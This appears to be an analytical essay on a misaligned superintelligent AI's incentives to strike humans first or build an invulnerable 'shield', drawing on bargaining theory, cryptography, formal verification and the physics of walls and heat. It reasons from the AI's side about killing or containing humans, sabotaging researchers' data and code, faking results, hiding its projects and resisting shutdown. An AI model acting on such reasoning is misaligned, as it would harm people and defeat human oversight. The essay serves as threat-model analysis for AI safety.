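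In Fearon's model, no peaceful arrangement is stable if the advantage of moving first exceeds the combined damage that war would do to the two sides. Suppose the AI wins 60% of the time if it strikes first, but only 30% if humans cut its power without warning. The advantage is then 0.3. If war does each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake, the combined damage is only 0.2, and whatever the two sides agree, at least one of them will prefer to attack. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case, and points out that even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. His doubt may not carry over to an AI, because humans could switch it off, which nobody can do to a state.

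### Dependence on human industry

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone while it still relied on something like today's infrastructure would probably destroy itself too. People run the power stations it needs and replace broken parts. Its chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a handful of specialised firms around the world, whose engineers learned much of their skill on the job. An AI might work out how to do all this alone, but it couldn't be confident without practice, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals.

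This kind of dependence makes an early strike less attractive. If the AI had only an even chance of keeping its industry going after a victory today, its 60% chance of winning would give it only a 30% chance of both winning and keeping its industry going. A strike would then be worth 0.2 of the stake, and *q* would have to exceed about 80% for a strike to be worthwhile.

The AI could avoid much of this loss by seizing control and keeping people at work. AI Impacts replies that the AI would then need the cooperation of skilled workers all over the world, which would be harder to get than that of a small, chosen group. A reader objected that the post misses obvious solutions to the AI's problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. This seems fair, since an AI could, for example, stockpile chips or wait while companies automated their own factories to save money. The need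 for human labour protects people better from extermination than from a coup, and neither protection will last long if people automate that labour themselves.

### Fear of rivals and successors

An AI might see danger in a more capable system long before that system attacked it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that humans' reasons for fearing advanced AI apply equally to an AI considering a more capable one. The new system might have different goals and the ability to achieve them.

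Salib thinks this applies even to an AI's own successors. He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips but came to value bending metal. It trains a more capable system with the same reward. The new system discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The first AI now has a stronger competitor for metal.

He expects AIs to understand this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can guarantee a successor's goals. An AI of about human ability would then prefer not to improve itself until it could guarantee those goals. This would delay the shield, because the AI would have to design it with the abilities it already had.

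It would also have reason to stop humans from building anything better. Salib suggests that AIs could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage hardware and fake results that lead to dead ends. If this form of containment worked, it would reduce *q* without killing anyone. But people who discovered the sabotage would probably try to shut the AI down, which would raise *q* again.

Humans might keep improving AI anyway, as Salib acknowledges. An AI that expected them to succeed would have to weigh the risk of creating an unreliable successor against the risk of falling behind, and might decide to improve itself. It might also be able to build mines, factories and backup copies without a more intelligent successor, although this would take a great deal of engineering.

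### Avoidance and cooperation

In nature, species whose interests conflict often live side by side. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents near their young, even though the wolves could easily eat the young, and people mostly avoid jellyfish by swimming elsewhere. An optimist could argue from such cases that even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability makes killing easier, but it also makes avoidance and trade easier, so it doesn't determine which of them the AI would choose.

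Like the earlier comparison with bees, this argument applies to a settled balance of power and has little bearing on a case where one side can foresee its own decline.

Trade could still help during the transition, because both sides would lose it if they fought. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights for this reason, which he and Salib discuss further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). He also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics. In Powell's inequality, lost trade adds to *d*. With the odds used above, humans would prefer to wait only if the destruction and lost trade together exceeded 28% of the stake.

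### How a nearly finished shield can provoke an attack

As long as humans can shut an AI down, it has to take their wishes into account. A shield would end that, even though it harms nobody directly. Humans might therefore attack the AI even if they were sure it would never attack them, because they feared the terms it would set from behind its shield. The shield would also let the AI attack without fear of retaliation, a worry that nuclear powers have had about each other's missile defences.

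*Colder Wars*, an essay on nuclear and space warfare, lists four things that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each would be devastating, nothing could stop them, and the victim would have too little warning to respond. The temptation weakened once attackers could expect the victim to hit back. If humans were relying on their ability to hit back at an AI, they would lose that protection once it finished its shield.

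The pressure to attack is likely to peak just before the shield is ready. While the shield is years away, humans can negotiate or look for a weakness in it, but if it will be ready next week, they have to attack now or accept whatever follows. The attacker might be a foreign government, which could bomb a data centre even if the owners were happy with their AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one of them develops superintelligence.

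The AI could hide its work, since people who don't know about a shield have no reason to attack it. But if they discovered the project late, the discovery would come at the most dangerous moment. The AI could also hold back some of its strength, for instance by leaving its owners with a working off switch. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its new power if this removes the other side's reason to attack. But Goldstein thinks a compromise over an off switch would be unusually difficult, because keeping the switch leaves the AI weak and removing it causes the shift in power that humans fear.

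### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew that the monopoly would end. *Colder Wars* recalls that some people urged them to strike before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The commitment problem seems to imply that they should have done so, but the United States did not attack.

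The damage a war would probably have done partly explains why the Americans did not attack. If they expected their chance of winning to fall by 30 percentage points, then under Powell's inequality they would attack only if war would destroy less than 23% of the stake. They had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

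The shift in power also looked smaller and more distant than the one in the AI example. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953. The bomb would bring the Soviet Union closer to equality with the United States, whereas the finished shield gives the AI a 99% chance of victory.

The monopoly is therefore consistent with the model but not strong evidence for it, because one can choose Δ and *d* afterwards to fit what happened. The inequality also has no term for the belief, held by many Americans, that starting such a war was wrong.

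The United States did try to solve the commitment problem. In 1946 it proposed putting nuclear energy under an international authority and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Each side would have had to trust the other during the interval, and the plan failed.

President Eisenhower considered preventive war after the monopoly had ended, but decided against it. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell uses the letter to illustrate a motive for war that requires no shift in power. A state may attack because a permanent defence would cost more than a war to remove the threat. An indifferent superintelligence would make the same comparison between shielding itself and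 removing humans.

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but did not cause the war on its own. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, as an example of a preventive attack.

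An early AI would be more like that reactor than like the Soviet Union. It might occupy a few known buildings, which an air force could destroy with few losses. An attack would be much harder, and would do humans more harm, once the AI had copies in many countries and ran services that people relied on. The AI could therefore become much safer from attack long before its shield was finished.

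## What a proof of security can establish

Copies in many countries would protect an AI from bombs, but each copy would run on a computer that somebody might break into. Identical copies would all share the same flaws. Mathematical proof is the strongest known way to rule out such flaws. Some proofs hold however strong the attacker is, which makes them especially attractive against a rival superintelligence of unknown strength. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

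A security proof starts from a description of the machine, a class of attackers and a definition of a successful attack. It then shows that no attacker in the class can succeed against the machine as described, or that each attacker's chance of success is below some tiny figure.

### Secrecy against unlimited computing power

In a cipher called the one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a string of random letters as long as the message. The sender shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by an amount given by the matching letter of the key. Neither side ever uses the key again. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that an eavesdropper learns nothing from the encrypted text except the message's length. For every message *m* and every encrypted text *c*,

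Pr(*M* = *m* | *C* = *c*) = Pr(*M* = *m*).

An eavesdropper who intercepts six letters encrypted with a one-time pad can find a key that decrypts them to ATTACK, but another, equally likely key decrypts them to DEFEND. More computing power doesn't help the eavesdropper tell which is right, so the proof of secrecy holds even against a superintelligence.

Shannon's theorem requires a key that is truly random, stays secret and is never reused. Soviet agencies reused keys in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of their messages. The theorem covers only secrecy, not tampering. An enemy who correctly guesses that the message is ATTACK can alter the encrypted letters so that the receiver decodes DEFEND. Separate methods detect such tampering, and some work even against an enemy with unlimited computing power. Those methods can still fail, but the sender and receiver can make the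 chance of failure as small as they like by sharing more key.

Before launching a spacecraft, an AI could load it with enough random key to encrypt centuries of messages. The method is much less practical for parties who have never met, or whose messages are longer than the key they share.

### Secrecy that depends on hard problems

Most encryption reuses one short key. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key, so the proofs consider only attackers who can perform a limited number of steps. In a common definition, the attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and guesses which it was. The cipher is secure if no attacker limited to *t* steps can guess correctly with probability above ½ + ε, where ε is a tiny number.

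Cryptographers usually prove a cipher secure by reduction. They show that anyone who could break the cipher could use the same method to solve a well-known problem, such as factoring a very large number. If factoring is infeasible, so is breaking the cipher. But nobody has proved that factoring is infeasible, or even that any secure cipher of this kind exists. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, has no such reduction. People trust it because experts have attacked it for more than twenty years without finding a serious shortcut.

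Decades of failure by human mathematicians are good evidence about what humans can do, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence can do. An attacker might also have a kind of machine that the proof didn't consider. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, so a cipher that depends on factoring would fail against anyone who had one.

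### Guessing a 256-bit key

Suppose that a cipher has no shortcut and the attacker has to try the keys one by one. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷, possibilities. Landauer's principle, which Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, explains, puts a price on running through them. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 2.7 K, the temperature of empty space today, an attacker who erases one bit for each key needs

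1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 2.7 × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules.

Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would yield about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, so the attacker would need about 17 million Suns. The light of an entire galaxy, roughly 10³⁷ watts, would take about ten billion years to supply that much energy. On average, the attacker would find the right key halfway through the search, which halves the energy needed. But these figures cover only counting through the keys, and testing each one would take many more steps.

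Lengthening the key strongly favours the defender, because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's. For a 512-bit key, the same count through every possible key would require about 10⁶¹ times the energy in all the ordinary matter of the observable universe, while the defender would only have to store 32 more bytes than for a 256-bit key.

The figure of 17 million Suns is not a true minimum, partly because erasing a bit releases less heat at lower temperatures. If the universe goes on expanding as it does now, empty space will eventually cool to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The count would then take around 2 × 10²⁴ joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a hundredth of a second. The attacker would have to wait more than a trillion years for space to get that cold.

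A more serious gap is that only erasing information requires this minimum energy, as Omohundro explained in the same talk. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run backwards, so it can compute an answer, copy it out, and then undo every step to recover nearly all the energy. An attacker with such a machine would be limited by time rather than energy. At 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram, the rate mentioned earlier for matter at the physical limit, a computer with the Sun's mass could count through all the 256-bit keys in about 18,000 years. Adding 64 bits to the key would increase this to more than 10²³ years.

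Quantum computers would reduce the number of steps. Lov Grover's search algorithm finds one key among *N* in about (π/4)√*N* steps, so a 256-bit key takes roughly 2.7 × 10³⁸. At 10¹⁵ steps a second, a single machine would need over eight million billion years. Splitting the search among a trillion machines would make it only a million times faster. No quantum algorithm can beat Grover's when the search has no structure to exploit. A defender can cancel its advantage by doubling the length of the key.

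None of this stops somebody from stealing the key. The key has to exist as a physical pattern in some device, and an attacker might read it out of memory, infer it from the device's power use or get it from a person who knows it. Owners also choose bad keys. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

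### A kernel with a proof

Good encryption is little use if the program that handles the key has a bug. The best-known attempt to prove software free of bugs is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes seL4 as a simple, fixed framework of rules that lets specialised programs cooperate. If the kernel works correctly, a hostile program can do only what its permissions allow.

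In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's C code always behaves as its formal specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof was around 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C, and a computer checked all of it. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and work on the proof exposed another 144.

The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of general tools. The proof of seL4 itself took 11 of these. The team estimated that a similar kernel would take about six person-years.

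Klein's team also listed the assumptions behind the 2009 proof, which were that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the kernel managed the processor's cache (its fast temporary memory) correctly, and that the assembly code, start-up code and processor worked as they should. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors by checking the translated program directly against the C code. Other proofs showed that a suitably configured kernel stops one program from altering or reading another's data. These don't cover every leak through timing, and a faulty chip could still break any of the guarantees.

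### What AI does to the price of a proof

The seL4 proof took 11 person-years. If the effort grew in proportion to the code, proving a million-line program would take nearly 1,300 person-years. Omohundro's Stanford talk puts the effort of writing a program that long at 5,600 person-months, or about 470 person-years. The proof would take almost three times as much labour as writing the program, and probably more, because the parts of a large program interact.

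Omohundro argued in the talk that people shouldn't write security software. He recalled about 30 lines of code that 15 researchers and students had examined over six months before anyone noticed that a rare sequence of events would make it fail. He wanted machines to write code and prove it correct, and in 2023 he and Tegmark thought AI was close to making this practical. They describe proof as a search problem in which the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but checking a finished one is quick. One checker they cite, for the formal mathematics system Metamath, is only 300 lines long. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker.

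Finding a proof is much easier if an AI can split it into independent parts. If each step offers two choices, a proof of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ candidates, while two independent proofs of 50 steps have only about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates in total.

Later results partly support their optimism. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Available models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but only 44% of the time in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Most of these programs were short, so the results do not show that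 a model could have verified seL4. But if AI cut the labour of such work a thousandfold, the kernel's 11 person-years would become about four person-days.

A superintelligence could presumably prove its own software correct using a negligible share of its resources. The proof would still depend on assumptions about hardware and on specifying the right thing. For example, a specification that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, which Tegmark and Omohundro think is easy to write, would still allow a thief to log in with a stolen password.

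### From secrets to hardware

Encryption can stop a thief from reading the data on a computer, but it can't stop someone from smashing the computer. The thief has to find one key among 10⁷⁷, whereas almost any violent rearrangement of the computer's atoms will stop it working. Vaporising a kilogram of silicon takes less than 20 million joules, about as much energy as burning half a litre of petrol releases. By Landauer's principle, the key search would take at least 10⁴⁷ times as much, so the enormous advantage that defenders have in cryptography doesn't extend to protecting the machine that holds the key.

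Mathematics can still help the data survive. An agent can encode its memory and goals into 100 pieces, so that any ten are enough to rebuild them and any nine reveal nothing. If it stores each piece at a different site, an attacker has to destroy at least 91 sites to destroy the data. If each site independently has a 50% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing the data is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. If each site's chance is 90%, the chance of losing the data is about 45%.

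The arithmetic is exact, but it assumes that the sites are independent, which it can't prove. A rival that discovered how the agent chose its hiding places might find all of them. Stored data can't act on its own, so the agent also needs a working computer and some machinery to recover. An enemy who controls the surroundings could prevent recovery without finding a single piece of the data.

### Provably safe systems

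Tegmark and Omohundro, writing about how humans might control AI, want to extend proof to physical devices. Their basic unit, which they call provably compliant hardware, performs an action only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. A graphics chip, for example, would not run a program that came without a proof of safety. Further rules would determine who could change the specification and how.

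They illustrate the scheme with terrorists who try to use AI to design and release a virus. The design program would produce only provably safe designs, and the chips would not run an uncertified program in its place. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require proofs of their own, so the terrorists would have to defeat every stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker who spends enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, so their defence aims to stop the attacker from taking it over. Sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation and electric and magnetic fields would detect an intrusion, and the device would warn the network, erase its keys or burn out its own circuits. They hope for proofs that the sensors would detect "every physically possible attack", but nobody has produced one. They also acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the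 self-destruction just to disable the device.

Proof of security is more useful to a superintelligence that contains humans than to one that tries to make itself indestructible. A superintelligence could use the scheme against humans by installing self-destructing locks in every chip factory and laboratory. People who smashed a locked chip would be no closer to building a rival. But when the hardware runs the superintelligence itself, destroying that hardware is what the shield was supposed to prevent.

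Even containment by locked devices would fail if humans could secretly build unlocked ones. A theorem about every registered factory doesn't cover an unregistered one, so the agent would still need the surveillance that Soares thought people would subvert. The Foresight Institute's chapter proposes computer security that doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is, but for physical dangers it relies on an "active shield" of watchers who watch each other.

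### When the model is wrong

The main objection to proofs about physical systems is that they are only as good as the model of the world they use. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible and argues that even if a design were provably safe under current physics, the proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Omohundro made a related point about AIs themselves in *Foresight Vision Talk* (2007), saying that a rational system has only beliefs about the world and must allow for the possibility that its model of physics is wrong.

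The model can also fail even if the physics is correct. Engineers describe a chip as a set of switches that are either on or off, but a real chip heats up, leaks radio waves and occasionally flips a bit when a cosmic ray hits it. Tegmark and Omohundro treat this as a research problem. They want to limit the error in each approximation and work out how far the device's behaviour could depart from the model. This would deal only with errors that people know how to describe, and an intelligent attacker would look for an effect that nobody had thought of.

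Suppose a proof limits an attacker's chance of success to δ, and the chance of an exploitable error in its assumptions is ε. The residual risk can be as high as roughly δ + ε. For a single guess at a random 256-bit key, δ is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so practically all the risk comes from ε. Christiano thought the chance of serious trouble from humans would be much less than one in a billion. An agent that is 99.9999% sure of its model can't get that assurance from a proof alone, because its remaining doubt is one in a million, which is at least a thousand times too large.

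The agent could add a second defence that depends on different assumptions. As with the hurdles between an escaped human and a rival AI, this multiplies the protection only if the two defences fail independently. They aren't fully independent if both assume the same physics, and the agent may not be able to avoid that.

Goertzel's objection is weaker if the attackers are unaided humans. They would have to find a mistake in physics that a superintelligence had missed, and exploit it while the superintelligence was watching. A rival superintelligence would have a much better chance.

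*On Controllability of AI* also reports an intuition that proving anything significant about an extremely complex system is probably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro partly answer this by leaving the complex system unproven and making it submit each proposed action, with a proof, to a simple checker. Their argument that safety requires proof is less convincing. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. This is correct for the machine as modelled. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof, and a proof that had to check a large computer's states one by one would be far too long to write down, so a system may be safe even though nobody can ever prove it.

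### Energy encryption

*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) suggested that a weak agent might protect itself from a stronger one through "energy encryption". The weak agent would take ordered energy, such as starlight, and scramble it in a way that only it knew how to reverse. If a stronger agent took over, the weaker one would throw away the key and the energy would become useless, so the stronger agent would do better to trade. Omohundro offered this as one interesting approach, and said that the balance between offence and defence among such agents was "only beginning to be understood".

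The blogger Mike Linksvayer heard the talk and thought the idea seemed impossible, but a reader of his post *Energy encryption* described a way it might work. A box with hot gas on one side and cold gas on the other can drive an engine, but a box of evenly lukewarm gas can't. The scheme divides the gas into cubes a nanometre wide and uses a secret key to shuffle them without losing any heat. Someone with the key can put the hot cubes back on one side and run the engine, but for anyone else the box behaves as if it were lukewarm, because measuring a cube's temperature would spoil it.

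In another comment under the post, someone reported asking Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who has worked on nanotechnology, about this. Merkle thought that an agent could store some energy so that only the key would release it, but that an attacker could still collect the hydrogen atoms and fuse them. This objection is powerful because fusion releases so much more energy than the key could protect. Heating a kilogram of hydrogen by 1,000 degrees takes roughly ten million joules, while fusing it releases about 6 × 10¹⁴, so the key would protect less than a ten-millionth of what the attacker could get.

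Another reader thought a credible threat to destroy the energy would work just as well. One advantage of encryption over a bomb is that a defender who survives the attack can unscramble the energy and use it.

Shulman worked out what such a threat might be worth. Suppose a defender can destroy 25% of its reserves before losing them, and the attacker would use up the equivalent of another 5% in fighting. The attacker would gain 70% by force, so the defender could offer 71% and keep the rest. Shulman added that the defender should hand over the 71% very gradually and keep the ratios steady, so that the attacker never had a reason to attack instead. The weaker side survives for as long as its reserves last, but it gives up most of them.

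Omohundro's slides *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) extend the idea from energy to the agent's whole body. Because problems are easier to pose than to solve, an agent could give itself a shape that was easy for it to maintain but hard for an enemy to sense, store and predict. This might defeat an enemy that wanted to capture the agent intact or take it apart for its resources. But an enemy that only wanted to destroy it could heat the whole region without predicting anything.

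Energy encryption has the same limit. It deters an attacker that wants the energy, but not a rival that only wants the agent dead, because that rival loses nothing when the agent throws away the key.

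## Physical limits on an impenetrable wall

A rival that only wants to destroy the agent needs to get a bomb, a projectile or a beam to the machine, and the obvious defence is a wall. No known material could make that wall impenetrable, because weapons can deliver far more energy than it takes to pull atoms apart.

### Energy per kilogram

Diamond has some of the strongest chemical bonds of any material. A kilogram contains about 5.0 × 10²⁵ atoms, and it takes 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules to free each one, so turning the whole kilogram into loose atoms takes

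5.0 × 10²⁵ × 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁷ joules.

Nuclear weapons draw on the much stronger forces inside atomic nuclei. A kilogram of uranium contains 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and each releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules when it splits. Complete fission therefore yields

2.6 × 10²⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules.

A relativistic kill vehicle, a projectile that destroys by striking at a large fraction of the speed of light, carries even more and needs no explosive. At 0.9 of light speed, each kilogram has a kinetic energy of

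(1/√(1 − 0.9²) − 1) × *c*² ≈ 1.29 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules,

about the same as a 28-megaton bomb.

In principle, then, a kilogram of uranium could atomise about 1,300 tonnes of diamond, and the projectile could atomise two million tonnes, a cube more than 80 metres on each side. A much slower projectile could still atomise its own mass of diamond. At 11 km/s, roughly the speed a spacecraft needs to escape from Earth, it carries the required 6 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram. Above that speed, a projectile has enough energy to atomise more than its own mass of any wall that relies on chemical bonds.

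Real weapons waste much of their energy overheating whatever is nearest, but they can breach a wall by cracking it, which takes far less energy than atomising it. More importantly for the shield reply, a defender who loses more mass than the attacker launches may still use fewer resources. Even with perfect efficiency, accelerating that one kilogram would use as much energy as all of humanity uses in 100 minutes, while the defender may be able to shelter behind rock that is already there.

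### Stronger materials and force fields

Physics allows matter far stronger than diamond. *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes* (Brown, 2012) examines ropes for lowering a box towards a black hole and derives a limit on their strength from the null energy condition, roughly the assumption that a ray of light never meets negative energy. The tension in a rope can't exceed its mass per metre multiplied by *c*². Flawless carbon nanotubes reach no more than about a hundred-millionth of that limit, and nothing that gets its strength from the forces between atoms can approach it.

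Electric field lines and the tubes of force that bind quarks together both reach the limit. But the tubes snap when stretched, turning their energy into new particles, and nobody knows how to build a wall out of either.

None of the four known forces could produce the force fields of fiction, which are invisible surfaces that stop everything. The two nuclear forces barely reach beyond a nucleus, and the gravity of ordinary matter only attracts. The fourth, electromagnetism, can deflect charged particles, but an electromagnetic field lets laser light through and barely slows an electrically neutral rock. A magnetic field also pushes back on the coils that produce it, so a magnetic wall can't withstand more pressure than its coils can, and the chemical bonds holding the coils together limit their strength.

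Magnetic fields would still be useful against charged debris. A field of one tesla, somewhat weaker than a hospital MRI scanner's, bends the path of a proton moving at 90% of the speed of light into a circle with a radius of about 6.5 metres.

A gravitational shield that pushed things away would probably need negative energy. *The Smeared Null Energy Condition* (Freivogel and Krommydas, 2018) proposes a bound that would forbid isolated regions of it. *Null energy condition and superluminal propagation* (Dubovsky, Grégoire and colleagues) proves that a large class of materials, including solids and fluids with the same properties in every direction, would be unstable if they broke the null energy condition. The paper's stable counter-examples all allow disturbances to travel faster than light. The bound is a conjecture and the proof has exceptions, so physicists haven't ruled out every such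 shield, but they have no reason to expect one.

### Thickness, layers and ablation

An ordinary wall can still be very thick. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) estimates that a 300-kiloton bomb exploding a few metres underground threatens bunkers down to about 200 metres, and a one-megaton bomb down to about 300 metres. These figures fit a rule that depth grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so an attacker needs a bomb eight times as powerful to reach twice as deep.

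This favours the defender, who may only have to dig a tunnel twice as long. By the same rule, destroying a bunker 700 metres down, about the depth of the deepest one the Council mentions, would take a bomb of nearly 13 megatons. Destroying one three kilometres down would take 1,000 megatons. The rule is uncertain at such depths, because the American data on how tunnels withstand nuclear shocks come from only eight underground tests.

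A one-kilogram relativistic kill vehicle would threaten a bunker about 900 metres down if it transferred its energy to the rock as efficiently as a buried bomb does. Even a planet's thickness of rock would not stop an attacker that controlled a star. Breaking the Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in about a week.

Layers can make a wall more effective without making it heavier. The National Research Council describes a bunker with two concrete slabs above its roof, separated by crushed rock and covered with soil. The slabs are meant to set off a bomb before it reaches the roof.

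A wall can also protect what is behind it by ablation, in which its surface boils away and takes the heat with it. A beam delivering a gigawatt to each square metre would take about three and a half minutes to burn through a metre of diamond, or longer if the vapour blocked some of the light. Natural wear is much slower. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) estimates that an aluminium side wall 0.15 millimetres thick would protect an interstellar probe from dust for about 100,000 years.

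Fast projectiles are also vulnerable because chemical bonds are weak. Suppose the defender places a thin sheet, weighing one gram per square metre, ten million kilometres in front of the target. A one-kilogram projectile ten centimetres wide would hit about eight milligrams of the sheet. At 0.9 of light speed, that collision involves 9 × 10¹¹ joules. If 1% of this energy heated the projectile, that would be about 150 times the energy needed to atomise a kilogram of diamond.

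The projectile would become a cloud. If the cloud spread sideways at 10 km/s, it would be over 700 kilometres wide when it arrived 37 seconds later. Each square metre of the target would then receive about as much energy as it would from three minutes of sunlight at Earth. The energy would arrive as penetrating radiation, which might still disrupt electronics.

A sheet covering every direction would weigh about as much as an asteroid 100 kilometres across, and an attacker could send a second projectile through the hole left by the first. The mass estimate is uncertain because there is no theory of how even a grain of dust hits a solid at relativistic speeds, according to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020).

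### A working computer has to shed heat

A perfect wall would be more useful for a stored copy of a mind than for a running one. The reversible computer described earlier could in principle run without giving off heat, but real computers make errors, and correcting them means expelling heat, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. In his example, a one-kilogram computer running at the highest speed physics allows would need an energy flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, even if it made only one error in ten billion operations.

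*A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings gives off heat, even if it never erases anything. The minimum heat per operation is proportional to the computer's speed, so running at a hundredth of the speed cuts the minimum heat flow by a factor of 10,000. A superintelligence could use this to hide behind a nearly closed wall, but it would then think 100 times more slowly than a rival that stayed in the open.

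Take a computer that produces a gigawatt of heat, about as much power as a large power station supplies, inside a sphere in empty space. In a steady state, all of this heat has to leave through the surface. A perfect radiator of radius *R* and temperature *T* gives off

*P* = 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. At 350 K, or 77°C, each square metre radiates 851 watts, so the sphere needs a radius of

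*R* = √(10⁹ / (4π × 851)) ≈ 306 metres.

With a radius of 100 metres, the surface would have to run at

*T* = (10⁹ / (4π × 100² × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^(1/4) ≈ 612 K,

which is hot enough to melt lead. The chips would be hotter still, because heat flows outwards only if the inside is warmer than the surface. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, gives a more realistic figure of 651 watts per square metre at 350 K, which would increase the larger sphere's radius to about 350 metres.

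Some designs could shrink the sphere, but none would allow it to be sealed. Fins add surface area, but they also radiate into one another, so the effective radiating area is that of the smallest smooth envelope around the whole machine. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) concludes that this kind of outer surface limits how fast an ordinary computer can run. An ideal heat pump could keep the chips at 350 K inside the 100-metre sphere, but it would use another 1.1 gigawatts, and the surface would reach about 740 K. If the sphere were sealed and full of water, the heat would bring the water from freezing to boiling in about three weeks.

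Getting energy inside the wall is easier than getting heat out. A gigawatt uses up only about a kilogram of uranium a day, so the agent could store decades of fuel behind the wall. But a reactor that turned a third of its heat into electricity would produce three gigawatts of heat for each gigawatt the computer used. The alternative is solar panels, which would have to be outside the wall.

An attacker can overheat the computer without breaking its radiating surface, by aiming an infrared beam at it. A surface that emits infrared light well absorbs it equally well at the same wavelengths, so the defender can't make the surface reflect the beam at those wavelengths and still use them for cooling. If the 306-metre sphere absorbed an extra gigawatt from the beam, as much power as the computer itself was using, its temperature would rise from 350 K to about 416 K, and many chips would fail.

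Radiators can also be punctured. Turyshev gives the chance that a radiator of area *A* escapes any puncture over a time *t* as exp(−φ*At*), where φ is the rate of punctures per unit of area. Large radiators therefore need many separate sections. A design in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) spreads the computing across the back of the solar panels, which radiate about 370 watts per square metre at close to room temperature. A gigawatt would need 2.7 square kilometres of panel, but no single hole could disable much of the system.

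The agent also needs sensors to detect attacks and a link to receive messages from its copies. Both have to pass through the wall, and an attacker can blind the sensors or send a hostile program over the link.

### Burial and its openings

Rock is cheap, but it conducts heat poorly. A gigawatt computer running 50 degrees hotter than the distant rock around it would need a radius of about 530 kilometres to shed its heat through the rock alone. A buried computer therefore needs pipes or shafts to the surface, and these are easier to attack than the rock.

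American officers call this approach a "functional kill". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*, one officer describes attacking a buried site's power, communications and ventilation to temporarily disable it. According to JNS's *Fordow*, an Israeli attack left the underground halls at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant intact, but damage to the electrical systems may have harmed the centrifuges.

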